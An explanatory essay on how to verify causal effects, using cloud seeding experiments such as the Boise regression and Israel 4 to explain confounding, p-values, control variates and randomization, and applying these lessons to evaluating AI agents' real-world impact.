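# How to verify that an AI caused a real-world outcome, with lessons from cloud seeding experiments

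## What does it mean to say that an action caused an outcome, and why is rain a hard case?

Causal attribution is the task of working out whether an action changed an outcome or merely came before it. The problem occurs wherever people act on something that also changes by itself. A patient may recover after taking a drug, for example, but many patients recover without it. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by sending messages, running software or adjusting equipment. If an agent takes over the heating of an office block and the gas bill falls, the cause may be the agent or a mild winter.

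Cloud seeding, the release of particles into clouds to make them drop more rain or snow, is an old and well-documented example. Since 1946, seeders have had to look for a small possible effect on rain and snowfall that vary widely from day to day. Operators usually decide for themselves when to seed. Their customers pay for extra water but can't tell it apart from the water that would have fallen anyway.

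### How seeding works

Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below 0 °C if they meet no particle on which ice can form. Meteorologists call such water supercooled. When air rises over a mountain and forms a cloud, many of these droplets evaporate on the downwind side before reaching the ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists are using this technique to make clouds produce snow* (2018).

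Seeders try to catch that water before it evaporates. They burn silver iodide in flares on aircraft or in generators on the ground, and ice forms on the smoke particles because their crystal structure resembles that of ice. Air just saturated with respect to liquid water is oversaturated with respect to ice, by about 1% for each degree below freezing, as Rauber, Geerts and colleagues (2019) explain in *Wintertime Orographic Cloud Seeding*, a review of seeding over mountains. Vapour therefore collects on the crystals, nearby droplets evaporate and replace it, and the crystals grow until they fall as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way down.

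Cloud seeding began at the General Electric Research Laboratory, where the chemist Irving Langmuir was studying clouds. Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand*, a history of the field, describes how Langmuir's assistant Vincent Schaefer put dry ice into a freezer full of supercooled mist in July 1946 and saw the mist turn to snow. That November, Schaefer did the same to a real cloud from a rented plane. Their colleague Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide worked too.

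Making ice in a suitable cloud is relatively easy, but it is much harder to say how much more snow or rain lands in the operator's target area than would have landed there without seeding. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), an assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, cites estimates of the increase from winter seeding that range from 0 to 20%. Its source, the World Meteorological Organization, gave no range for summer clouds.

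### The counterfactual

The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the same case without the action, which is called the counterfactual. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with two patients. Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies within five days, but he would have lived without it. Hera receives a transplant and lives, as she would have without it. So the transplant killed Zeus and made no difference to Hera's survival. In symbols, each patient has an outcome Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it, and the treatment has an effect on that patient if the two differ.

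Nobody ever sees both what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A patient either gets the heart transplant or does not. Likewise, once an operator has seeded a storm, no rain gauge can measure the rain that would have fallen without seeding.

The difficulty of knowing what the weather would have done anyway has both helped and hurt rainmakers. In 1915 San Diego hired Charles Hatfield to end a drought, and he evaporated a secret mix of chemicals from wooden towers. Twenty-eight inches of rain fell over 17 days, and the flood washed out more than 100 bridges. In October 1947 Langmuir's team dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was moving out to sea. Several hours later the storm turned round and went on to strike Savannah, Georgia. According to Invention &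 Technology, the seeders denied responsibility because hurricanes had made such turns before. That was a fair reply, but it applies equally to any shower they might have counted as a success, since showers also occur without seeding.

Holland describes a way around the problem, which is to assume that conditions would have stayed the same without the action. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago and nothing else has changed. They would not be sure if the light had been flickering all evening. Early seeding tests met the assumption rather well. Researchers dropped dry ice into stratus, a layer cloud that can stay uniform over large areas for a long time, and ice appeared where and when theory predicted. They could repeat the test at will. Nobody needed elaborate statistics to believe the result, according to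 the National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification*, a chapter from a 2003 review of the field.

Rain on the ground is a harder case. No two storm clouds are identical, and they mix constantly with the air around them and last for unpredictable lengths of time. They also affect one another. In a few experiments, tracer material that researchers released beneath one cloud turned up in rain from its neighbours, so a nearby cloud counted as untreated may have had some treatment. A small number of large storms bring most of the rain, so one of them can swing the average for a whole group. A rain gauge is fairly accurate where it stands, but rain varies so much over short distances that the average for an area carries large errors.

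When cases can't be assumed to be alike, Holland's alternative is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect in a single case. Researchers seed clouds on some days, leave them alone on others, and compare the mean rainfall. But an average can hide effects on individual cases. Hernán and Robins describe an imaginary family of 20 in which a transplant would kill six members who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Ten die whether everybody has the operation or nobody does, so the average effect is zero, even though the treatment determines whether 12 people live or die. Seeding that brought on rain in some storms and suppressed it in others could also have an average effect of zero.

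The averages are also worth comparing only if the treated and untreated days were alike to begin with.

### Noise and confounding

An invented example shows two ways they can differ. Half of all days are wet and bring 20 mm of rain. The other half are drier and bring 5 mm. Seeding has no effect.

Suppose a coin toss decides which days the operator seeds. After ten seeded and ten unseeded days, the seeded group might contain seven wet days and the unseeded group three. Their averages would then be 15.5 mm and 9.5 mm, a gap of 6 mm produced by luck alone. This is noise, variation in the outcome that has nothing to do with the action or the reasons for taking it. Its effect on the averages shrinks as data accumulate, and after 500 days of each kind the gap will rarely exceed 1 mm.

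Now let the operator choose. Operators look for promising clouds, so this one seeds 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. Over 100 days the record looks like this:

| | Wet days (20 mm) | Dry days (5 mm) | Average rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 40 | 10 | 17 mm |
| Unseeded | 10 | 40 | 8 mm |

In this example, seeded days bring more than twice as much rain as unseeded ones, even though seeding has no effect. The weather is a confounder, a condition that affects both whether the operator acts and the outcome. Collecting more data will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, because the averages will still be close to 17 mm and 8 mm after 1,000 days.

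The bias grows with the operator's skill at predicting rain. If the operator seeds a share *s* of the wet days and 1 − *s* of the dry ones, seeded days average 15(2*s* − 1) mm more rain than unseeded days. That is 3 mm when *s* is 60%, 9 mm at 80% and 15 mm at 100%. An operator who predicted rain perfectly would show the largest difference, even though the seeding had no effect. Honest operators can produce this bias too. GAO points out that seeding can only work when the right kind of cloud is present, so choosing the day is part of doing the job well.

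Medicine has the same problem. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example that smokers carry cigarette lighters and have more strokes, so lighters will seem to cause strokes if nobody accounts for smoking. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide to research on the effects of drugs, describes the closest match to the seeding operator's choice, which is called confounding by indication. The doctor's reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the illness, also affects how the patient fares. A drug can look harmful because sicker patients get it, much as seeding looks effective because operators seed promising clouds.

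An analyst who knows which days were wet can correct for the operator's choice of days simply by comparing seeded wet days with unseeded wet days. If both got 20 mm of rain, the apparent effect of seeding disappears. But real operators choose days using forecasts, radar and unrecorded hunches, so an analyst can correct for only part of their judgement. Early rainmaking researchers also chose their own seeding days, which could have introduced a bias they may not have noticed. Later researchers assigned the days at random to prevent this.

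### P-values, confidence intervals and two kinds of error

A standard statistical measure for noise is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the action had no effect and every other assumption behind the analysis held. In the coin-toss trial of 20 days, luck alone would produce a gap of 6 mm or more in favour of seeding about 6 times in 100, so the p-value is about 0.06. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles it to 0.12. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower, and neither value meets that threshold.

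A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data by that same standard. For the 20 days, it runs from roughly 1 mm less rain to 13 mm more. The 95% means that if researchers computed such intervals in many sound studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

A false positive (Type I error) is an apparent effect that isn't real, and a false negative (Type II error) is a real effect that goes undetected. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 5% of sound trials of a useless treatment will produce false positives. The rate of false negatives depends on the size of the effect, the amount of noise and the number of cases.

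People often misread p-values. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the treatment has a 5% chance of being useless, or that a researcher who announces an effect has a 5% chance of being wrong. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if the treatment does nothing, that researcher is certainly wrong, and the 5% refers to how often this error would happen over many tests. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misunderstandings in every group, from students to people who teach research methods.

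A result that misses the threshold doesn't prove there was no effect, either. GAO cites a Wyoming project that found an average precipitation increase of 3% over 118 randomized cases. The analysts could not distinguish that increase statistically from zero, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a 3% increase.

None of these measures detects confounding. As Greenland and colleagues stress, a p-value depends on every assumption in the analysis, and a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. Suppose an analyst runs a standard test on 1,000 days from the operator who picks wet days to seed. The 95% interval for the effect of seeding will run from about 8.3 to 9.7 mm, and the p-value will be practically zero, even though the true effect is zero. Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between seeded and unseeded days, but the test cannot separate the effect of the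 silver iodide from the operator's choice of wet days.

### From the seeder to the AI agent

The parts of the seeding problem have close counterparts when an AI agent acts in the world, for example when it goes through a company's unpaid invoices and decides which customers to remind.

| Cloud seeding | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The operator | The AI agent |
| A storm or a day | A case: one unpaid invoice |
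| Rainfall in the target area | The outcome: payment within the month |
| Rain that would have fallen without seeding | Payment that would have come without a reminder |
| The operator's choice of promising days | The agent's choice of which customers to remind, and when |

If the agent sends reminders mainly to customers who always pay a little late, most of them will pay soon afterward, as they would have anyway. Seeding clouds mainly on days when rain was already likely creates the same problem. An agent that predicts payment well may pick such customers more accurately than any clerk, so its record will overstate its effect more. This matters a lot if somebody trains or pays the agent by results.

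Stakeholders told GAO that cloud seeding operators who evaluate their own work may have an interest in good results, because a contract extension can depend on them. A company that sells an AI agent and reports on its performance is in much the same position.

The comparison with cloud seeding is weakest where the actions are digital and easy to repeat. Nobody can rerun a storm, but a developer can often return an agent to the same point in a simulated task and run it once with an action and once without. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a single pair of runs is weak evidence, but the developer can run hundreds. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used randomization instead of replays. In simulated tasks, including a customer-support desk for an online shop, they randomized at each eligible step whether a reviewer would check the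 agent's proposed action before it took effect. A single run could supply many randomized decisions, whereas a seeding experiment might get one from a whole day. They estimated that review raised the success rate for several kinds of order handling.

Those customers were simulated, though. Once a real customer has read a reminder, we can't rerun the same invoice without it, just as we can't rerun a storm.

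AI systems also change far more from one trial to the next than silver iodide does. Hernán and Robins warn that “the effect of a heart transplant” has no definite meaning if Zeus would survive under one surgeon and die under another. An agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions, which is in effect a change of surgeon. An AI trial that runs for several years, as a seeding experiment can, may therefore end with a precise estimate for a system that its developer withdrew years earlier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with trials that give only some people access to an AI system, recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study and reading any single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. *From More to Better* (2026), by Chou,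 Schultzberg and colleagues, including experimenters at Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, counts keeping evaluation in step with changing AI among the main jobs of their profession.

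## Can a comparison with an untreated area or an earlier period show an effect?

Commercial seeders try to seed every suitable cloud, which leaves no comparable unseeded days, so evaluators have usually used other places or earlier years for comparison. Either comparison is weak by itself, because the earlier years may have been drier for natural reasons, and no two areas always get the same natural precipitation, as Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon point out in *Statistical Techniques and Key Issues for the Evaluation of Operational Weather Modification*. The target-control design, also known as historical regression, combines the two comparisons.

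### How the design works

The evaluator picks measuring stations in the target area and others in a control area, upwind or off to the side, where the seeding material should not arrive. For every past winter without seeding, they average the snow at the control stations (X) and at the target stations (Y). They then fit a straight line through the pairs:

Y = A + BX

In a seeded winter, the evaluator puts that winter's control average into the equation to predict how much snow the target would have received without seeding. Any snow beyond the prediction counts as the effect of seeding.

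*Reexamination of Historical Regression Analysis Applied to a Recent Idaho Cloud Seeding* (Super and Heimbach, 2003) discusses the equation Y = −1.68 + 1.16X, which two evaluators, Griffith and Solak, fitted for the Boise River basin from 32 unseeded winters. X is the average snow at the control stations and Y is the predicted average at the target stations, both measured as inches of water. If the control stations average 20 inches in a seeded winter, the equation predicts 21.5 inches at the target stations. If the target stations actually average 24.1 inches, the excess is 2.6 inches, or 12%.

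Comparing the target area with a control area greatly reduces noise. Snow in the control area is a control variate, a measure that the action can't affect but that helps predict the outcome. In the Boise data, it accounted for 96% of the variance in the target area's snow. The remaining 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one fifth as large as the original (√0.04 = 0.2), which makes it possible to detect a much smaller effect.

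Comparing whole winters also avoids the bias that arises when the operator seeds only promising days, because a winter's total includes the days the operator skipped. Hsu and Changnon recommend comparing months or seasons for this reason in *Using Historical Data to Evaluate Two Large-Area Operational Seeding Projects*. They accept that including the skipped days dilutes any effect and makes it harder to detect.

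But the prediction is reliable only if the old relationship between the two areas would have continued without seeding.

### How the comparison goes wrong

The relationship between measurements in two places can drift over time, for example when trees grow up around a gauge or a run of warm years affects low ground more than high ground. In simulations that Hsu and Changnon cite, worst-case drift doubled the false positive rate from its nominal level. They suggest halving the significance threshold to compensate, for example from 0.05 to 0.025. Economists who compare AI-exposed occupations with less exposed ones also rely on the earlier relationship between the two groups staying the same.

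The timing of a project can bias the result too. Communities often start seeding after several years of drought. If the drought was worse in the target than in the control area, those years lower the fitted line, and an ordinary recovery looks like an effect of seeding. Hsu and colleagues advise leaving out the last few years before seeding began. The end date can also cause bias, because sponsors tend to stop when the first seasons disappoint, or to stop and publish once the results look good. Hsu and colleagues have no similar remedy for this.

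Seeding material can also reach the control area. If seeding adds 10% to the target's snow and 4% to the control's, a simple comparison shows an increase of only about 6% (1.10/1.04). Material that lingers for hours or days can shrink the measured effect in the same way, and Long's *Effects of Silver Iodide Cloud Seeding* cites work in Colorado and New Mexico where this happened. Contamination therefore usually makes an effect look smaller, and would exaggerate it only if seeding reduced precipitation in the control area.

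A change in measurement error around the time seeding starts will also look like an effect of seeding. *Six Hour Analyses of the Bridger Range Randomized Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding*, a later paper by Super and Heimbach, reports that a wind of 5 metres per second can halve the snow that a gauge catches, even with a standard wind shield. Snow can also form a bridge across the gauge's opening and keep more from falling in. Errors that stay the same every year do little harm, because the fitted line already accounts for them.

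Finally, an evaluator who has already seen the results can, perhaps without meaning to, pick control stations that happened to have a dry winter. The Boise project shows how drift, a misleading measurement and this freedom to choose controls can combine.

### Twelve per cent more snow in Idaho

Operators seeded the Boise basin from 20 ground generators for four winters, 1993 to 1996. Griffith and Solak compared the snow on the ground on 1 April at ten target stations and seven control stations. In every seeded winter, the target stations had 5% to 17% more snow than predicted from the control stations, and Griffith and Solak reported an average increase of 12%. They had chosen the stations after the first seeded winter, which showed a gain of 16.5%.

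Super and Heimbach repeated the analysis and got almost the same result, 11.6%. Then they noticed that two of the control stations sometimes had no snow on 1 April, because snow had been melting before the measurement. At four of the seven control stations and three of the ten target stations, the amount of snow on the ground decreased during March in 44% to 78% of winters. Melting affected the control stations more because they were 840 feet lower on average.

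A warm March therefore lowered the control average more than the target average. The equation then predicted too little snow for the target, and the difference looked like extra snow from seeding. The usual amount of melting would have mattered less, because the fitted equation already reflected it, but melting became more common. In 7 of the 31 winters up to 1991, snow did not increase during March at any of the three most melt-prone control stations. The same happened in 9 of the next 10 winters, including all four seeded ones.

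The simplest check was to use the snow on 1 March instead, and the average excess dropped to 3.8%. If seeding had added 12%, most of the gain should have been there already, unless March was an exceptionally good month for seeding.

To test whether chance could explain their results, Super and Heimbach drew four winters at random, treated them as the seeded ones, refitted the line and repeated this 1,000 times. The random draws produced a result at least as large as the real one about 1% of the time for 1 April and 29% of the time for 1 March. Super and Heimbach warn that neither figure is a proper p-value, since nobody had assigned the seeding at random. The 1% is probably too low because random draws scatter the four winters across the decades, whereas the real seeded winters were close together, in a period when melting was pushing most winters above the line.

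Super and Heimbach also showed that a close fit to past data does not guarantee a reliable estimate. They added seven control stations to the original seven, and these 14 stations can form 16,383 different groups. For the 1 April data, 306 of these groups fitted the past at least as well as the original seven, with a correlation (R) of 0.98 or more. Only eight of the 306, including the original group, gave an average increase that would round to 12% or more. Super and Heimbach suggest that Griffith and Solak chose that group by chance and did not realise how serious the melting was.

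| Snow measured on | Control stations used | R | Average excess in the four seeded winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Original seven | 0.980 | 11.6% |
| 1 April | Original seven, with the line fitted only to winters since 1982 | 0.988 | 8.0% |
| 1 April | Best-fitting group of all | 0.986 | 8.2% |
| 1 April | A group picked to show little effect | 0.983 | 0.4% |
| 1 March | Original seven | 0.983 | 3.8% |
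| 1 March | Best-fitting group after dropping stations with frequent February melt | 0.983 | 2.8% |

The 1 March rows are the most believable, though they miss the last part of the seeding season. The evidence for a 12% increase disappeared, but these rows don't prove that the seeding failed. An increase of 3% or 4% would be worth having, and four winters are too few to tell it from zero.

Super and Heimbach recommend publishing the list of stations and the method before the first seeded winter, and having people with no stake in the result do the evaluation. Publishing first would have removed the suspicion of cherry-picking, but it would not have revealed the melting, which was discovered only because somebody asked what the stations were measuring.

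### Two early disputes

Irving Langmuir, whose laboratory started cloud seeding, was often told that the rain he took credit for would have fallen anyway. When he claimed to have caused rain in New Mexico in July 1949, critics replied that a front from the Gulf of Mexico had brought it, according to Time's *Weather or Not*. He responded by seeding on a weekly schedule and looking for a weekly pattern in the rain, since there is no natural reason for rain to follow the calendar week.

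One generator in New Mexico released silver iodide every Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Time reported that Langmuir found a marked seven-day cycle in rainfall, especially in the Mississippi and Ohio valleys. The cycle was real, and it was unusually strong from February to April 1950. But Howell writes in *Night Versus Day Cloud Seeding in Langmuir's Periodic Experiment* that a delegation from the National Academy of Sciences visited Langmuir that October and left unconvinced that he had caused it.

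Three days later Langmuir changed the schedule to seed once a week, on Mondays for eight weeks, then on Fridays for eight weeks, and so on. This was a better test, because a natural weekly rhythm would not be expected to shift by four days whenever he did. But it still could not fully isolate the effect of his seeding, because commercial operators were by then seeding widely on days they chose themselves.

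After Langmuir stopped seeding weekly, very strong seven-day cycles appeared again in two of the later 28-day periods. Langmuir thought that commercial seeding timed to coincide with storms had strengthened the rhythm. According to Howell, he also thought that seeding without a regular schedule could suppress it. If so, seeding could explain either a strong or a weak rhythm, so neither could be evidence against his theory. Howell concluded that the question “remains unsettled” and that nobody had offered an acceptable theory of how seeding at one site could have such an effect.

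The original schedule gave Langmuir far fewer independent tests than it seemed to. A natural weather cycle that lasts seven days and repeats for three months will match a weekly schedule a dozen times in a row, but those matches are closer to one coincidence than to twelve. He also had no control area, because the supposed effect covered much of the country.

The other dispute was about commercial projects. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, inflated claims by rainmakers and fierce criticism from scientists led Congress to set up an Advisory Committee on Weather Control in 1953. The committee's final report estimated that seeding winter storms over western mountains increased precipitation by 10 to 15% on average. The estimate came from an early form of historical regression, which *Statistical method of evaluating augmentation of precipitation by cloud seeding* (Thom, 1957) describes.

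Several statisticians, including Brownlee in 1960 and Neyman and Scott in 1961, attacked the analysis. One of Brownlee's objections was about who chooses the storms to compare. An operator can list the storms they seeded, but nobody can identify from old records the storms that the same operator would have chosen. The seeded and historical storms may therefore differ even before any silver iodide is released. A close fit between the target and control areas doesn't solve this if the storms that look promising also tend to bring more precipitation to the target area.

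Many statisticians concluded that only randomized experiments could give reliable evidence. Hsu and colleagues were reluctant to agree, because more than 20 years of such experiments had not settled the matter and commercial projects had produced a lot of data. They proposed stricter rules instead: using whole months or seasons, keeping the same instruments and fixing the analysis in advance.

Hsu and Changnon tried much of this on two commercial projects of the 1970s, in Kansas and Oklahoma. They found no significant change in rainfall in either, which shows that historical comparisons don't always make seeding look effective. They did report a significant 39% fall in hail damage in the eastern part of the Kansas target area, but its p-value was 0.06, the lowest of 12 comparisons. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and even further above the halved threshold.

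### Does randomizing cheat the customer?

An alternative is to leave some suitable clouds unseeded at random. Operators usually object that their customers are paying for water that a random pause would withhold. Gabriel and Changnon acknowledge in *Piggyback Weather Experimentation* that farmers who hire a seeder usually insist on using every opportunity, especially in a drought.

The reply assumes that seeding works, which is the question at issue. Gabriel and Changnon compare this with medicine, where doctors may assign treatments at random while they are unsure which is better, but must stop once the evidence is overwhelming. The evidence for seeding was not yet overwhelming.

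The possible loss of rain is also small. Suppose seeding adds 10% whenever it is used. Where 100 units of rain would fall naturally, seeding every time gives 110 and skipping a random fifth of the opportunities gives 108, a loss of under 2%. If seeding does nothing, the customer loses no water and may learn that it isn't worth paying for. Gabriel and Changnon suggest that farmers might accept leaving about 20% of opportunities unseeded. If rainfall is equally variable in both groups, this 80/20 split needs about 56% more opportunities than an even split to reach the same precision.

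For customers who insist that every cloud be seeded, Gabriel and Changnon propose randomizing between seeding methods, such as a high and a low dose of silver iodide. A store manager opens a numbered envelope in private and hands over the assigned mixture in an unmarked container, so neither the pilot nor the people reading the gauges know which mixture it is.

A clear difference between the doses would show that at least one of them affects rainfall. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because both doses might work equally well or not at all. The comparison is also slow. In one example, a trial that needs 8 years to detect a 20% gain from seeding needs 16 years to detect a 14% difference between two methods. The customer's objection is therefore a reason to keep the unseeded share small, but a poor reason to eliminate it.

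The owner of an AI agent that chases unpaid invoices has the same two options. The agent could skip the reminder for a random fifth of the customers it selects, or it could remind all of them and randomize the wording.

### An AI agent and a known answer

When randomization is impossible or the action has already happened, analysts have to adjust for the differences that the records show. AI agents now do some of this work. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one agent on a case where a randomized answer exists.

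The case is a US job-training programme that LaLonde studied in 1986. Because the programme had assigned people at random, researchers could estimate that it raised 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. Chou and colleagues replaced the randomized comparison group with people from two general surveys, PSID and CPS, who differed greatly from the trainees. A plain comparison then made the training appear to reduce earnings by $15,205 using PSID and $8,498 using CPS.

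The agent, called oci-agent, follows a fixed procedure that Netflix developed. It uses people's recorded characteristics to fit two models, one that predicts their earnings and another that predicts their chance of taking the training. If either model is right, the estimate will be close to the truth in a large sample, as long as the records cover everything that affects both training and earnings. The procedure also drops people whose predicted chance of training is so high or low that the other group has hardly anyone like them. In a second role, called the critic, the language model reviews the results and can withhold certification.

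LaLonde's result is famous, so a language model could have remembered it. Chou and colleagues renamed the columns, resampled the data and shifted the trainees' earnings to change the correct answer. When they gave a model these data without the full procedure, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift and were almost never close to $1,794, so it was not reciting the original result.

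Over 20 resampled versions of each survey, the full procedure had a median error of 19% (about $340) with CPS and 52% (about $930) with PSID, on an effect of $1,794. These errors are much smaller than those of the plain comparisons, which missed by more than $10,000 and got the sign wrong. When the language model wrote its own analysis, the error was not reliably smaller than the effect. The critic certified the PSID estimate in only one of the 20 runs, because too few people in that survey resembled the trainees.

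This is good evidence that a careful agent can remove most of a very large bias when the records contain the characteristics that matter, and can sometimes recognise when the records are not comparable enough. But disguising the data hid the answer only from the model. Researchers have tested adjustment methods on these same data for decades, which gave the procedure an advantage it won't have on a new problem. The main limitation is that even a more capable model could not adjust for a seeding operator's unrecorded hunches, and the checks on recorded characteristics might all pass despite the remaining bias.

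Netflix's own use of the agent is closer to the usual situation. Chou and colleagues wanted to know whether trying a new kind of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. A language model working without the procedure produced a polished report, but oci-agent's estimate of the effect was only a quarter as large. The lower estimate is more plausible, since the first people to try something new are often already the keenest subscribers. It also applies to a narrower group, because the agent excluded subscribers who were very unlikely to try the new offering. Netflix can't randomly assign people to enjoy something, so it has no experimental result like the $1,794 to check the estimate against.

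## How does a randomized seeding experiment work?

In a randomized experiment, the operator still picks the promising days, but seeds only a randomly chosen subset of them. Even unrecorded hunches behind those picks therefore affect the seeded and unseeded days alike.

The Israel 4 experiment is a good example because *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati et al., 2023) describes its design and mistakes in detail. It ran from 2013 to 2020 in northern Israel, in the basin that drains into Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee). Operators had routinely seeded clouds there since 1975, based on two earlier experiments, and the Israel Water Authority wanted to know how much rain this seeding produced.

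### The day comes before the envelope

Staff at the national water company first checked the forecast. It had to show wind blowing from the planes' flight line toward the target area, some cloud tops there colder than −8 °C, and at least 2 mm of rain there, since seeding on drier days would not have been worth the cost. If the forecast met these conditions, the staff watched satellite and radar images for clouds and checked that they had a plane, open airspace and a working radio link. They declared the day eligible only when every condition held, and then opened the next sealed envelope, which contained the instruction to seed or not.

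The order matters because staff who opened the envelope first could let the instruction influence which days they included. On a doubtful day, someone told to seed might decide that the clouds weren't worth a flight, while someone told not to seed would have no reason to reject the day. Doubtful days would then drop out of the seeded group but stay in the unseeded one. In the invented climate, half of all days bring 20 mm and half bring 5 mm. If the staff rejected half of the 5 mm days after seeing an instruction to seed, the seeded days would average 15 mm and the unseeded days 12.5 mm, so seeding would appear to produce a 20% gain even though it had no effect.

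The experimental unit was usually a 24-hour day starting at 06:00 UTC, to match the rain gauge readings. If suitable clouds first appeared after 20:00, the staff merged the day with the next one into a 48-hour unit. Otherwise much of the rain from those clouds would have fallen after the measurement ended. Each type of unit had its own stack of envelopes.

The project's statisticians filled the envelopes in balanced blocks, assigning seeding to seven of every 14 consecutive 24-hour units and six of every 12 consecutive 48-hour units. Simple coin tosses could have put most of the seeding into one wet winter. With the blocks, the numbers of seeded and unseeded units never differed by more than four in any winter. But anyone who knew the rule and kept count could have predicted the last envelope in each block, and might have held back a very promising day if they expected it to go unseeded.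 The statisticians therefore did not tell the staff about the blocks.

On days assigned to seeding, a plane burned silver iodide along one of three routes while 16 generators released it from the ground. Over seven winters the staff declared 206 units, and the envelopes assigned 103 to each group.

### Two slips and a plane that stayed on the ground

Some envelopes were duplicates, so the staff used four of the random assignments twice. Another envelope was labeled "24–48" for the 48th unit in the 24-hour series, but the staff opened it for a 48-hour unit. These errors affected only a few units, and the assignments still came from a random list. The analysts reproduced the errors in their statistical test.

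In one unit assigned to seeding, the ground generators ran but the plane never took off, because the clouds never justified a flight. Almost no rain fell. The analysts still counted the unit as seeded, following a principle called intention to treat, which keeps every unit in the group it was randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterward. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial from medicine, contrasts this with as-treated analysis, which groups people by the treatment they actually received, and per-protocol analysis, which keeps only those who followed their assignment closely enough.

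A per-protocol analysis of Israel 4 would have dropped the unit that was assigned to seeding but had no flight, raising the average rain on seeded units by about 1%. Dropping one unit makes little difference, but the bias grows if many are dropped. Planes stay on the ground when the clouds are poor, and analysts can't remove the matching days from the unseeded group because those days had no flights to cancel. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, and that excluding or moving cases afterward can undo this.

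Intention to treat measures the effect of deciding to seed, not the effect of silver iodide on a cloud. Planes took time to fly up and down the line, and there were often delays when one replaced another, so seeding reached only a small fraction of the suitable clouds. Its effect on those clouds could have been larger than its effect on the whole target area. But the Water Authority was paying for the whole operation, so it needed to know the effect on the whole area. For the same reason, a company that tests an AI agent on unpaid invoices should keep in its analysis the invoices on which the agent crashed before sending a reminder.

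### One main question

Before the experiment began, the steering committee fixed one primary hypothesis, that seeding increases rainfall in the primary target area. It planned a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, so only an increase would count as evidence.

In *Comment*, part of a debate about seeding research, the statistician Gabriel separates confirmatory analysis, which tests the hypothesis the experiment was designed for, from exploratory analysis, which searches the same data for new ideas. An experiment can include both, but exploration offers many chances to find a pattern by luck, so its findings need to be confirmed in another experiment. The Israel 4 plan allowed researchers to look for effects in particular kinds of weather only after they had answered the main question, and required them to correct for the number of comparisons. If those comparisons had been part of the main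 test, each would have needed a stricter threshold, and the experiment would have been much less likely to detect a real increase in rain.

The committee also planned to check the results after four years. If seeding worked, every unseeded day wasted water, so the committee wanted to be able to stop early. But testing twice at a threshold of 0.05 could raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%, because either test could produce a false positive. The committee therefore required a p-value below 0.001 at the early check and below 0.049 at the end. Since those thresholds add up to 0.05, the overall false positive rate could not exceed 5%.

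### The double ratio

In a properly randomized experiment, the seeded units averaged 15.77 mm of rain in the primary target area and the unseeded units averaged 13.27 mm, a raw gain of 19%.

But the seeded units would probably have been wetter anyway. For each unit, the analysts had a computer forecast of rain in the target area, from a weather model that contained no seeding. The forecasts averaged 11.90 mm for the seeded units and 10.21 mm for the unseeded ones, a difference of 17%. The analysts used the forecast as a control variate and combined the four averages in a double ratio:

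DR = (R_s / R_u) / (C_s / C_u)

Here R is the average measured rain, C is the average of the control variate, and the subscripts stand for seeded and unseeded units. A value of 1 means no effect. With these averages,

DR = (15.77 / 13.27) / (11.90 / 10.21) = 1.188 / 1.166 ≈ 1.02

Benjamini and colleagues report 1.018, the figure before rounding, which is an increase of 1.8%. The same thing happened throughout the region:

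| Area | Measured rain, seeded ÷ unseeded | Forecast rain, seeded ÷ unseeded | Double ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary target | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.018 |
| – subarea N6 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.046 |
| – subarea N7 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.980 |
| – subarea N8 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 0.980 |
| Secondary target (N3) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.995 |

Every area had 16% to 22% more rain on seeded units, and the forecasts account for most or all of the difference in each. The five rows aren't independent evidence, because the same storms crossed all the areas.

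The forecasts were about 12% too low on average. This doesn't affect the double ratio, because an error of the same proportion in C_s and C_u cancels out. A control variate only has to reflect how the natural rain differed between the two groups.

### What randomization guarantees

Randomization guarantees that nothing systematically favours either group. If the team could repeat Israel 4 many times, the seeded units would have better natural conditions in some repetitions and worse in others, and the differences would average out. The great advantage over adjusting for recorded differences is that this holds even for conditions that nobody measured or thought of.

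Randomization does not guarantee that the groups are alike in any single experiment. In Israel 4, the envelope draw happened to give the seeded group wetter weather. Judging by how much the rain varied, an imbalance that large in favour of seeding would occur in roughly one draw in ten. Blocks don't prevent this, because they balance the number of units in each group and not the amount of rain.

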